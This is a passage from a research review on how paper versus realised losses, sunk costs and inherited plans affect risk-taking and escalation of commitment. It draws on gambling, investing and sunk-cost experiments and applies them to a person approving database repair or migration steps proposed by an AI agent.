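Merkle and colleagues interpret positive skew as necessary for the effect, but their experiments leave some room for doubt. With 70 people behind in the last lottery, the 95% interval around the 5-cent estimate runs from roughly −20 to 30 cents, which includes the 16 cents they found with the long shot. These participants were already betting €1.73 out of a possible €2, so they could not bet much more. Many also had no reason to, because their usual bet was enough to recover their losses if it won. For example, someone who bet €1.60 each time and lost once would be 32 cents down, and winning the same bet would bring back twice that.

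In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019), participants chose among lotteries and tended to pick negatively skewed ones, which usually pay off. They took less risk after a loss and more after a gain, and it made little difference whether the result was realised or on paper. So with gambles that usually pay off, a loss may make people more cautious even while it remains open. People may trust such a bet less after a loss because the loss surprises them, but Nielsen's results don't establish this.

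The laboratory evidence is most relevant to long-shot repairs. Suppose a recovery tool has a one-in-six chance of restoring everything and wastes an hour if it fails. An approver who still hopes to get the data back should find it more tempting than one who has accepted the loss. The experiments give no evidence that people facing a loss they haven't accepted are more willing to take a different kind of gamble, such as running a script that works 95 times in 100 but otherwise destroys the database.

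That may not hold for repairs, however, because in the lotteries a high chance of winning went with a small prize. The most a person could win on the last bet was €12 with the long shot, €2.66 with the even chance and €0.80 with the bet that usually won. A repair can have both a high chance of success and a large prize, since one run of a script may restore ten hours of data. If people are attracted by the chance to get back to zero, such a repair could be very attractive after a loss despite its negative skew.

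Merkle and colleagues found a hint that being able to break even matters. In the lottery with even chances, 22 people had paper losses. Those too far down to recover in one bet cut their stakes by 38 cents, while those who could still break even raised theirs by 11 cents. With so few people, the difference was not significant.

Adjusting a bet also differs from approving a plan, because participants could change their stakes by a few cents, whereas an approver usually has to accept or refuse the whole plan. In the even-chance lottery, 53% of participants did not change their last bet. An average shift of 16 cents doesn't show how many approvers would switch from refusing a plan to accepting it.

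### How repeated attempts change the skew

A series of attempts can have a different skew from a single attempt. Suppose each attempted repair has an even chance of recovering one hour of data or destroying one, and the approver allows at most five attempts. If they stop as soon as they are an hour ahead, they have a 69% chance of finishing with that gain and a 31% chance of finishing behind, by 2.2 hours on average. If they instead stop as soon as they are an hour behind, they have a 69% chance of losing an hour and a 31% chance of finishing ahead, by 2.2 hours on average.

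Each attempt is symmetric and both plans have an average result of zero, but the first plan is negatively skewed because the approver keeps going when things go badly. Lambrecht cites Ebert (2020), who shows that stopping rules have this effect. Someone who likes long shots would do better to stop when behind and continue when ahead, so chasing losses doesn't fit that preference well.

An approver may not notice this as it happens, because they approve one attempt at a time and each has a fair chance of improving things. The large, unlikely loss comes from the series of attempts as a whole, which nobody has asked them to approve.

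### Gamblers outside the laboratory

Casino records let researchers study much larger losses than they could impose in an experiment. Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking*, used records of individual slot machine players at a Swiss casino. They treated losses during a visit as paper losses, because the player could still win the money back, and assumed that the losses were realised when the player went home. Within a visit, players took more risk after losing, especially after losing a lot. On the next visit, players who had lost a lot took less risk, while those who had lost little behaved as before. The dividing line between small and large losses was about $188, according to Zhang, Rights and colleagues (2024), in *Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino*.

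This matches Imas's account, but players decide for themselves when to leave. Days pass between visits, and a player who lost heavily may have less to bet with. The published version, *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (Flepp, Meier and Franck, 2021), also covers players who were ahead and reports that their risk-taking rose during a visit too. Some of the rise may therefore come from the length of the visit or from players getting used to the stakes.

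Zhang, Rights and colleagues measured how long gamblers waited between sessions, using records of 1,909,681 sessions by 15,544 people at an online casino in British Columbia. Slot machine players waited about 9% longer when their loss was one standard deviation above their own average, and about 7% less when their win was that far above average. Roulette players were the exception and came back about 5% sooner after a larger loss. The amount won or lost, the type of game and the time of day together explained only 5% of the variation in waiting times.

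A minority of people may chase losses even when averages like these don't show it. In a study that Zhang, Imas and Clark describe, people with gambling problems returned to the venue an average of 11.3 days after a loss, compared with 15.1 days for other gamblers. Xuan and Shaffer (2009) examined 226 customers of a sports betting site who had closed their accounts because of gambling problems. These customers bet larger amounts and lost more in the weeks before they closed their accounts. Because the sample included only people with gambling problems, the study illustrates chasing but doesn't measure how common it is.

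Suhonen and Saastamoinen (2018), in *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, followed individual horse-race bettors and found that they took less risk after losses and more after gains, mostly betting money they had already won. The bettors also preferred to break even, but they could pursue this with less risky wagers. People can therefore want to break even without taking more risk, and an approver who badly wants full recovery might look for the safest way to get it. But when a restore can recover only half the data and a risky repair is the only route to the rest, full recovery requires taking the risk.

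### Investors and settled losses

Meyer and Pagel (2022), in *Fully Closed*, studied investors whose fund holdings were sold for them, so the results don't depend on when people chose to sell. An investor who had held the right investments should have put all the money into a similar fund. Investors reinvested 83% of the money on average if the sale produced a gain and 40% if it produced a loss. Meyer and Pagel find that neither tax nor active rebalancing explains the difference.

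This is some of the best field evidence that people become more cautious after a realised loss, because the investors did not choose when to realise it. It isolates the effect of closing a mental account less cleanly than the envelope experiment does, because people whose fund lost money may have concluded that funds are a bad investment and reinvested less for that reason alone.

People often avoid closing a losing account when they have the choice. According to Evidence Investor, a website about investing, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked 189,530 Chinese investors through the boom and crash of 2013 to 2016 and found that earlier losses strengthened the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares and hold losing ones, by around 10%. Holding a falling share keeps a risk open, but it requires no action, so it is a weaker sign of risk-seeking than buying more. The nearest equivalent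 in an incident would be an approver who puts off the restore because starting it would make the loss of five hours of data final. They might do this without wanting to gamble on a repair.

The difference between open and closed losses does not fully explain the conflicting results for futures traders. If traders treat the whole day as one account, a morning loss is still open in the afternoon, which would explain why Coval and Shumway found that traders took more risk. But the same reasoning applies to the traders Frino and colleagues studied, and they took less risk.

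### Skill and experience

Experience does not necessarily protect people from chasing losses. Several studies suggest that biases fade with practice, but in Lambrecht's poker records the chasers were the more skilled players. They were also a minority. Among the most frequent players, about 15% were chasers in each of the two low-stakes sets of matches, which cost $3.50 to enter, and 6.5% were in the $60 matches. Between 7% and 11% were more likely to continue when ahead. Lambrecht could detect no link to gains or losses in the rest, so an average across all the players would have described very few of them.

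Players chased losses less at higher stakes, which is mildly reassuring for costly incidents. But Lambrecht did not assign players to stakes, and people who chase may run out of money before they reach the expensive tables. The cost of chasing was also easy to overlook while playing, because the site took a fee from every match, so a drop in matches won from about 54% to 53% was enough to halve players' profits.

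Ending a session also affected players differently. After a losing session, players with no detectable bias waited about six hours longer before starting again, and those who tended to continue when ahead waited about 12 hours longer. Chasers waited only about an hour longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may not have treated the loss as final when the session ended.

Lambrecht suggests that success could encourage people to chase losses. Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues (2008) found that people who chase and fail are less likely to chase again. A good player fails less often and so has fewer chances to learn not to chase. If the same is true of engineers, those whose risky repairs have usually worked would be the most willing to try another after a loss. Some of that willingness would be justified, since they may be better at such repairs.

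People may also judge their skill from the wrong evidence. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) studied customers of a Dutch bank and participants in experiments. Those who more often sold investments at a gain became overconfident, apparently because they judged themselves by their realised results and paid less attention to investments they still held at a loss. In the experiments, this overconfidence led them to take more risk. Closing mental accounts can therefore increase risk-taking over time if people close mainly the successful ones. This conflicts with the simple version of Imas's explanation, in which closing an account leaves the next decision unaffected by the last.

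### How firm the evidence is

The realisation effect is supported by much less data than the theory behind it. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people on average become less sensitive to each further unit of gain or loss, as the value function assumes. The pooled laboratory estimate comparing realised with paper losses comes from fewer than 170 people in two experiments. Recent studies with large samples have mostly tested related ideas, such as myopic loss aversion and the disposition effect.

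The safest prediction from this work is that an approver who thinks the data may still be recoverable will probably accept a repair with a low chance of success more readily than one who considers the data lost. It is much less certain that the first approver would take more risk than they would have without the loss. The directions in the table come from bets and investments, so applying them to recovery actions is an inference.

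| Condition | Direction of the effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss still open | More risk than after the same loss once closed, but not reliably more than before the loss | Imas; Merkle and colleagues; Meier and colleagues |
| Loss closed by moving real money | Less risk | Imas; Merkle and colleagues; Meyer and Pagel |
| Loss closed only on a screen | Less risk in some versions, no clear effect in others | Merkle and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
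| Break-even within reach | More risk if only a gamble can reach it; bettors may otherwise choose a safer route | Thaler and Johnson; Suhonen and Saastamoinen |
| Break-even out of reach | Less risk | Thaler and Johnson; a small subgroup in Merkle and colleagues |
| Positive skew (long shot) | Open losses lead to more risk than closed ones | Imas; Merkle and colleagues |
| No skew | No clear difference between open and closed losses | Merkle and colleagues |
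| Negative skew (usually works, rarely does great damage) | Less risk after a loss in one study, little change in another; little difference between open and closed losses in either | Nielsen; Merkle and colleagues |
| Greater skill or experience | Mixed: practice weakens some biases, but the poker players who chased were more skilled | Lambrecht |

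## Why do people carry on with a costly plan that is going badly?

The gamblers in these experiments chose a fresh bet each round. An approver partway through a plan is deciding whether to continue something already running, so approving the next step can feel like just letting it go on. Escalation of commitment can be a mistake, but continuing after bad news is often the right choice. The results of several of the best-known experiments could reflect either one.

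### When finishing is the mistake

Suppose a team is moving a service to a new database when the supplier of the old one agrees to keep supporting it. The company no longer needs the migration, and the service will run equally well on either database. An AI agent asks for approval to finish the move. Finishing would take 10 more hours and has a 40% chance of failing, in which case repairs would take another 30 hours. Rolling back would certainly take 15 hours.

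Finishing: 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 hours expected

Rolling back: 15 hours

The approver should roll back. If only 2 hours of work remained, with the same risk of failure, finishing would take an expected 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 14 hours and would be the better choice. The two options take the same expected time when 3 hours remain.

Neither calculation includes the hours already spent. If one team has worked for 90 hours and another for 10, and both have 10 hours left, the first migration is 90% complete and the second is half complete. If both teams can roll back in 15 hours, both should do so. An approver who lets the first team finish because it has already spent 90 hours wastes seven more hours on average.

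### Staw's two divisions

Research on escalation began with Staw's (1976) *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in which 240 business students role-played investment decisions for a company with falling earnings. The company had $10 million of extra development money for one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The story then skipped ahead five years, and participants saw how both divisions had performed before dividing another $20 million between the two divisions.

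Staw varied two things to create four groups of students. Some students chose which division received the first $10 million, while others read that someone else had chosen. The chosen division then either became profitable or kept losing money, and the other division did the opposite.

In Staw's study, students gave far more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had. Staw concluded that responsibility for a bad result can make people invest more in the decision that led to it.

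The story gives no figures for what another dollar would earn in either division, so no allocation is clearly wrong. A struggling division might need the money more. The evidence of bias is that students who read the same bad news allocated money differently depending on whether they or another manager had made the earlier choice. Even this difference could arise without bias. Students who picked consumer products probably had a reason, such as expecting the market to grow, and might still believe it five years later, while students who read about another manager's choice had no such reason.

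Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only the condition in which participants chose a division themselves and then got bad news about it. Their participants either cut that division's funds or split the money about equally. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) ran all four versions in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave a division more money if it was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it.

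That replication left out a step in which Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice briefly. Białek and colleagues dropped it because explaining a choice can also affect how well people remember the facts. But if people escalate to defend a decision, being asked to defend it may be part of the cause. An entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failed replication and a 2022 study with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose design the researchers registered in advance, found partial support for Staw.

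Escalation may also fade quickly. Staw and Fox (1977) recorded three consecutive decisions after a project began to fail, and the escalation disappeared after one further allocation. An approver who has to agree to each stage of a migration might therefore escalate after the first bad news but not after the next.

### The aircraft problem

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) varied how much people had already spent. Students imagined running an airline company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish their plane.

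Another group read that the company had not started developing such a plane. An employee suggested spending the last $1 million of the research funds on one, when the rival was already selling a better plane. Only 10 of 60 students (17%) agreed.

In case students had assumed that a $1 million plane would be a poor one, Arkes and Blumer changed the amount in the second story to $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. They also asked new participants to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already invested and 34% among those who had not. Optimism may make people continue, or people may become optimistic to justify continuing. Either way, a difference of seven percentage points seems too small to explain why five times as many people wanted to go ahead.

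The problem is not a clean test of sunk cost, because the two projects differ in more than the money spent. A plane that is 90% complete is more likely to fly than one that an employee has just suggested. People may also want to finish a project simply because it is nearly done.

In Arkes and Blumer's simplest problem, students may have chosen the more expensive trip because its price suggested that it was better, not because they had already paid for it. They imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then found that both were on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and the money was gone whichever trip they took, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. In another version, students won a free trip to either place, with the same two prices attached, and 44 of 86 chose Michigan even though they had spent nothing. When Arkes and Blumer gave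 the original question to 181 more students, about a third chose Michigan, and having studied economics made no difference.

### Four explanations

Researchers have several explanations for escalation, and these often predict the same behaviour. To tell them apart, an experiment has to test a change that only one explanation predicts will make people stop.

| Explanation | Why people continue | What should make them readier to stop |
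|---|---|---|
| Loss framing | Stopping makes a loss certain, while continuing might avoid it | Describing the same results as gains, or removing any chance of recovering the loss |
| Self-justification | Stopping means admitting that their own decision was wrong | Learning that someone else made the decision |
| Not wanting to appear wasteful | Stopping leaves something they paid for unused | Finding another use for it |
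| Nearness to completion | Finishing is attractive in itself | Having the same work left on a plan that has barely begun |

The loss-framing explanation applies prospect theory's value function to projects: a further loss feels smaller after a large one. Arkes and Blumer add that people especially dislike losses that are certain, and in their example, abandoning the plane makes the $10 million loss certain. Davis and Bobko (1986) reported that describing results in negative terms could lead people to escalate their commitment in decisions about public spending.

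This explanation works much less well for the migration. A successful plane might earn back its cost, but no result of the migration can return the hours already spent. Finishing the migration saves time on average if its chance of failure is below about 17%. Under Tversky and Kahneman's value function, an approver who counts only the hours still to come would accept a chance of failure of up to 18%, and one who also counts 60 hours already spent would accept up to 17%. So loss framing can't explain why someone would approve a plan with a 40% chance of failure if they knew the odds.

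Staw attributed escalation to self-justification, which predicts that people who made the original decision will put in more money after bad news than people who did not. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) described earlier research as showing this. But people also escalate when they have no decision of their own to justify. Arkes and Blumer rewrote the aircraft problem so that students judged a company called Acme instead of imagining that they ran it. Of those told that Acme had already invested, 37 of 58 (64%) wanted to continue, compared with 2 of 37 (5%) of those told that it had not. The 64% was lower than the 85% in the original version, so feeling responsible may add to the effect, but most of the effect remained without it.

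*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reached a similar conclusion in an experiment with 257 undergraduates. Responsibility for the plan and bad results both increased escalation, but escalation also occurred when neither was present. Choosing an approver who did not start the plan may therefore not eliminate escalation.

Arkes and Blumer preferred a third explanation, that people don't want to appear wasteful. They tested it with a story that had no failing project and no loss to recover. Students imagined buying a TV dinner for $3 and later an identical one for $5 so that a friend could join them. The friend cancelled after both dinners were cooked, and the students had to eat one and throw the other away. Most had no preference, but 21 of 89 chose to eat the $5 dinner and only two chose the $3 one. Throwing away the more expensive dinner apparently felt more wasteful,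 although neither choice could save any money.

Wanting to avoid waste can also make people spend less. In another story, the owner of a printing company spends $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers a much better press for $10,000. Of the students who read that the company had bought trucks, 77% took the offer, compared with 53% of those who read that it had bought a press. The earlier spending was the same in both versions, so loss framing predicts no difference. Self-justification might predict one, because replacing a week-old press suggests that buying it was a mistake.

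*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996, but only two replicated. In one of those, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. If the same motive affects approvers, they should find it easier to stop a migration when the team can reuse its scripts elsewhere. This is easy to test because a study can vary whether the scripts are reusable without changing how long the migration takes to finish or roll back.

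The company in the aircraft problem had spent $10 million and was also 90% of the way through, so the problem can't be used to separate sunk cost from the completion effect, which is a greater willingness to continue because a plan is nearly finished. Garland and Conlon (1998) varied spending and completion separately. People were more willing to continue when a project was closer to completion, but the study found no typical sunk-cost effect. The students who wanted to finish the plane may therefore have cared more about how close it was to completion than about the money already spent.

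A completion effect can lead an approver to the right decision for the wrong reason, because a nearly complete plan usually has little work left. The two migration teams both have 10 hours of work left and should roll back, but one is 90% complete and the other 50%. An approver who cares about the remaining work will treat them alike, while one drawn to completion will be more willing to let the first team finish. This mistake is easier to make when an AI agent reports progress only as a percentage.

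### Good reasons to continue

A plan that has gone badly can still be worth finishing, most simply because little work remains. In the migration, finishing is the wrong choice with ten hours left but the right one with two, even though the team has spent more by then. An approver who becomes more willing to continue as spending rises may only be responding to having less work left.

Past work can also provide good news about a plan, not only the bad news of an overrun. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. Waiting longer can be sensible because the time already spent waiting makes the bus more likely to come soon. Similarly, a migration that has already moved the most difficult records may have a better chance of success than it had at the start.

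The clarity of earlier feedback seems to affect whether people carry on. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had participants decide repeatedly how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some received clear feedback at first and others ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback escalated. Their response may have been partly reasonable, since people who have seen confusing results have less reason to trust the next one. An unexplained error count during a migration might lead to the same response.

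Experience with a different plan is a weaker reason to carry on, since a mistake on one project is usually a poor guide to the next project's chances. It can still affect people's decisions. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one.

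Continuing can also protect the approver's reputation. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults in total, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they continued after an earlier investment than if they stopped. When there was no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. The results also held when real money was at stake. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 people in which decision makers who continued also earned more trust.

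An approver might continue a failing plan to avoid looking unreliable. As with gambling for resurrection, this is reasonable for the approver even if the company would do better to stop. But reputation can't be the whole explanation, because Dorison and colleagues found that people were about as likely to escalate their commitment in private as in public.

### Experiments that rule these reasons out

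Staw's experiment does not rule out any of these reasons, because participants had no forecasts, might have had grounds for their first choice, and were imagining a senior job in which people would judge them. The aircraft problem keeps the remaining spending equal but does not rule out the other reasons.

Arkes and Blumer came closer to isolating the effect of sunk cost in an experiment with theatre customers. They randomly gave the first 60 buyers of season tickets no discount, $2 off or $7 off the usual price of $15, then counted the tickets they used. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The two discount groups used almost the same number of tickets over the first five, although people trying to get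 their money's worth would be expected to use fewer tickets the less they had paid.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, note that customers who paid more may have assumed the plays were better. They also note that later field experiments with discounts on water treatment, mosquito nets and tutorials found no sunk-cost effect. One reason might be that a discount feels like a gain, so people have no loss to recover. If so, an experiment should also include prices that are higher than people expect.

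They tested this online with 1,806 people, who used money from an earlier task to buy a ticket to a counting game. The price was randomly set at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, and participants learned it only after buying the ticket. They knew the possible prices and the average earnings in advance, so a high price did not suggest a better game. Everyone played the same game and could stop at any time.

Raising the price by $2 made people play 1.1 minutes longer, in a game that lasted 13.8 minutes on average. The effect was very small (0.09 standard deviations) and narrowly missed statistical significance in a test that looked only for an increase (p = 0.054). It became significant after adjusting for participants' demographics. The researchers did not find that unexpectedly high prices had a stronger effect than low ones.

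A second test, covering 11,328 videos, used a browser extension to change how soon viewers could skip the advertisement before a YouTube video: immediately, after five seconds or after ten. A longer wait did not make people watch more of the video overall. Viewers who had to wait ten seconds were 5.2 percentage points more likely to leave before the video started than those who could skip at once. This makes the test harder to interpret, because someone who leaves during an advertisement is avoiding a wait still to come, which isn't a sunk cost. The overall result could therefore hide a small sunk-cost effect among those who stayed.

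These results are much weaker than those from imagined projects. Wang and Keil (2007) combined 20 sunk-cost experiments and found a large average effect, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. Those projects are the closest match to a database migration, but a scenario about a software project has the same weaknesses as one about a plane. People may also act differently when the consequences are real. Białek and colleagues describe a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in imagined scenarios and the opposite effect in a task where they had to act.

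Time and effort are more relevant to approvals than ticket prices. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that Soman (2001) found a weaker sunk-cost effect for time than for money. Evidence on mental effort was also inconsistent until recently. One early study found that people were more likely to stick with a product if choosing it had taken more thought, but several direct replications failed.

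In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) argued that these studies had tested the wrong kind of choice. Someone choosing between two products gets one of them either way, whereas someone who abandons an unfinished project gets nothing for their work. They therefore asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online to decide whether to invest effort in small projects with a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success. To invest, participants had to solve an arithmetic problem. Some projects needed only one problem, while others required a second, and participants saw its difficulty and the new odds before deciding whether to continue.

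The researchers compared these second decisions with decisions about projects that required solving only one problem. The remaining effort and the odds were the same, but people were substantially more willing to continue if they had already solved a problem. When the next problem was hard, they were also more willing to continue after a hard first problem than after an easy one. Being halfway through the project might explain the first result, but not the second, because both groups in that comparison were halfway through.

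However, selection could explain part of both results. Participants reached the second decision only if they had agreed to solve the first problem, which excluded the occasions when they felt least willing. Accepting a hard first problem also takes more willingness than accepting an easy one. The results still suggest that past effort matters, but assigning the first problem to everyone would provide stronger evidence.

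The table shows how far each experiment rules out the good reasons for continuing.

| Experiment | Less work or cost remaining | Useful information | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw's two divisions | No | No | No |
| Aircraft problem | Yes | Partly: a nearly finished plane is more likely to work | No |
| Theatre tickets | Yes | Partly: a higher price may suggest better plays | Mostly |
| Counting game | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
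| Arithmetic projects | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The counting game is the strongest evidence that money already spent has little effect by itself. But it involved only a few dollars and no colleagues, and no one had to admit that a project had failed. Escalation at work could still be common and costly if it comes mainly from being close to completion, concern for reputation or poor forecasts. In that case, the migration's percentage complete and estimate of remaining hours would be more likely sources of error than the hours already on the timesheet.

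### Continuing a plan and taking a risk

In the migration example, finishing is also the high-variance action, because it takes either 10 hours or 40, while rolling back always takes 15. An approver who chooses to finish might be attached to the plan or want to take a risk, and we can't tell which from this one decision.

Swapping the figures for finishing and rolling back would show whether an approver is attached to the plan or seeks risk. Suppose finishing definitely takes 15 hours, while rolling back takes 10 hours but has a 40% chance of failing and adding another 30. The rollback might be this risky if nobody had tested it. An approver who is attached to the plan will still want to finish, which is now the better choice. One who seeks risk will now roll back, despite choosing to finish in the original version.

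People's response to an earlier loss can also depend on whether the next decision is presented as part of an investment or as a new bet. Weber and Zuchel (2005) gave participants risky decisions with the same odds and results, presented either as a portfolio of investments or as lotteries. With the portfolio, people took more risk after losses than after gains, which fits escalation of commitment, but with the lotteries they took more risk after gains, which is the house-money effect.

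An AI agent might ask "Continue the migration, which is 90% complete?" or ask the approver to choose between a job with a 60% chance of success and a rollback that takes 15 hours. If approvers respond like Weber and Zuchel's participants, the first question would make a risky plan more attractive after a costly start, and the second might make approvers more cautious. This is an inference from investment decisions. A test would need to give the same odds and remaining hours in both messages, because approvers who aren't told about the 40% chance of failure could approve the plan without being biased.

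## Does it matter if the approver did not cause the loss or start the plan?

Approvers often inherit a problem. An engineer may come on shift six hours into an outage, or take over a database migration that a colleague planned and an AI agent has half completed. The right choice is the same whoever did the earlier work. Whether a newcomer finds it easier to stop depends on why people escalate their commitment after losses.

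Self-justification, Staw's explanation for escalation, should weaken most when the approver did not start the plan, because they have no earlier decision to defend. Dislike of waste may not weaken at all, since people can regret wasting 90 hours of a colleague's work as much as 90 hours of their own. How close the work is to completion also doesn't depend on who did it.

The effect of loss framing is harder to predict because it depends on the newcomer's reference point. An engineer who arrives after the data is lost may treat the damaged system as the starting point and be less drawn to a risky repair. But if a colleague's handover note lists ten hours of missing data, the engineer could adopt the colleague's reference point instead. People in the gambling experiments faced their own losses, so the results don't show which response is more common among newcomers.

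Someone who takes over a plan can also feel obligated to the person who did the work. This could make the newcomer more reluctant to stop than the original planner.

### Other people's sunk costs

Most theories of sunk cost assume that people respond only to what they have spent themselves. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) tested whether they also respond to what others have spent. In eight experiments with 6,076 participants, other people's sunk costs influenced choices across a wide range of imagined situations. Olivola mentions one earlier article with a similar idea (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) but argues that it never properly tested the effect.

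The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes four of the experiments. In one story, participants were at a potluck dinner and felt full after a couple of bites of a rich slice of cheesecake. The cake was worth $50. Either the participant or a friend had bought it, for $15 in a sale at a local bakery or for $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. Participants then chose whether to finish the slice. The other three stories involved basketball tickets, a tennis club membership and a hotel film. People chose the less enjoyable option more often when the cost was high, whether they or someone else had paid.

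The cake had the same stated value in both versions, so participants had little reason to think the $60 one was better. This avoids a weakness of Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip scenario, where the price could suggest quality. Olivola's second experiment also used conflicting trips, with non-refundable flights to Cancun and Montreal on the same weekend and economy seats of equal quality. Participants chose a trip, then reported which they would have preferred if sunk costs had played no part. They were more likely to choose the trip they liked less if it had cost more than the other, even when friends had bought the tickets.

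A third experiment came closer to a work project. Participants decided whether to continue with cello lessons or with a research project at an airline company, and other people's spending again affected their decisions.

A person might finish an expensive cake to avoid hurting the friend who bought it. That would be a valid reason, because eating the cake can still prevent the friend's disappointment. Olivola therefore varied whether the buyer was the participant, a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger. Social closeness made no clear difference, and it did not matter whether the buyer would see the participant's choice. According to Discover Magazine's *How the Sunk Cost Fallacy Impacts Your Relationships*, Olivola's explanation is that people dislike waste, whoever paid.

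Quartz's *Sunk costs make us feel chained to other people’s bad decisions too* reported that people were "just as likely" to persist when someone else had borne the cost. The experiments support a weaker claim, that people's own costs and other people's costs affect choices in the same direction, though not necessarily equally. All the costs were imaginary, so the effects may be weaker with real money or time.

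In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) found that 23% of people kept an inferior lottery that they had worked for, but only 7% kept one that they had been given. An approver who inherits a plan and knows nothing of its history may resemble the second group. But nobody had worked for the free lottery, so the comparison doesn't test whether a colleague's effort would have made people keep it.

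### Removing waste from the experiment

Psychologists use a waste-free design to test whether people continue only because they dislike waste. In this design, the earlier investment can serve a new goal, as when another team can reuse the migration's scripts. Stopping then wastes nothing, so any remaining effect of past work must have another cause.

*Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 1,481 people. Participants were more likely to escalate when another person had put in effort, even when that effort would not go to waste. In the second experiment, the other person's effort could increase escalation more than the participant's own did. If self-justification explained the escalation, the participant's own effort should have had the larger effect. The third experiment suggested that people continue partly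 because they believe others expect them to.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to inherited plans. It found no evidence that participants responded differently when they had shared in the original decision than when the other person had made it alone. An approver who attended the planning meeting might therefore feel no more bound by a colleague's work than one who joined later, although the experiment could have missed a real difference.

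*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a 2025 preprint, reports two preregistered experiments that measured what people did in a purpose-built task, not what they said they would do. In the first, people persisted more after investing effort themselves, even though stopping would waste nothing. In the second, people persisted more when a partner had invested effort.

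Participants in the second experiment also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decisions, an effect the researchers had not predicted. This is compatible with Olivola's finding about being observed, because being watched can make people persist more in general without making them respond more strongly to someone else's investment.

In the doctoral dissertation *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, which includes three preregistered waste-free studies, Mattei (2026) argues that social pressure explains persistence better than a cognitive bias does. Mattei concludes that people persist to protect their reputation and relationships, especially when others have invested or when staying committed makes them look reliable. Escalation fades without an audience or an obligation. Mattei also finds that voters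 reward decision makers who stay committed, which fits the higher ratings and greater trust that Umphres and Dorison and colleagues measured.

Two findings are harder to explain by obligation. Dorison and colleagues found that people escalated about as often in private as in public, and Olivola's participants responded to money that a stranger had spent. Obligation could still explain both if people feel they should respect others' work, even a stranger's, and even in private. But this makes obligation harder to distinguish from a dislike of waste. The waste-free experiments show that people can persist when there is no waste to avoid. To find out how much avoiding waste adds to persistence, a researcher would have to compare the same decision with and without a further use for the earlier work.

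### When an AI system did the earlier work

These explanations lead to different predictions about an approver who takes over a plan from an AI system. The table compares this approver with one who did the work personally and one who inherited it from a colleague.

| Reason to continue | Approver did the work | Colleague did the work | AI system did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Strong | Weak | Weak, unless the approver agreed to earlier steps |
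| Loss framing | Present if the approver counts from before the loss | The same | The same |
| Dislike of waste | Present | Present | Present if the work was costly |
| Obligation to another person | Absent | Strong | Weak or absent |
| Nearness to completion | Present | Present | Present |

Dislike of waste should make an approver as reluctant to abandon an AI system's work as a colleague's if the two cost the same, but often they won't. If 90 hours of an agent's computing cost the company less than one hour of an engineer's time, abandoning the agent's work wastes less money.

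In the nearest experiment, *Investing in Commitment* (Székely and Michael, 2018), students played a computer game in which they steered a snake towards apples with a partner, one controlling left and right and the other up and down. The apples appeared more and more slowly, so each round became boring, and the student decided when to end it. Before each round, the partner had to decipher a string of distorted characters to unlock the game, which took four seconds for short strings and 16 seconds for long ones.

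An algorithm always played the partner's part. In the first experiment, students believed they were playing with a person they had just met in the waiting area. In the second, they knew that the partner was an algorithm. In the third, they deciphered the characters themselves. Székely, Powell and colleagues later repeated the game with students who believed their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa (*The Perception of a Robot Partner’s Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, 2019). These students had watched videos of the robot practising. Each version had 26 participants.

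| Who unlocked the round, as students understood it | Average playing time after a hard string | After an easy string | Difference | p |
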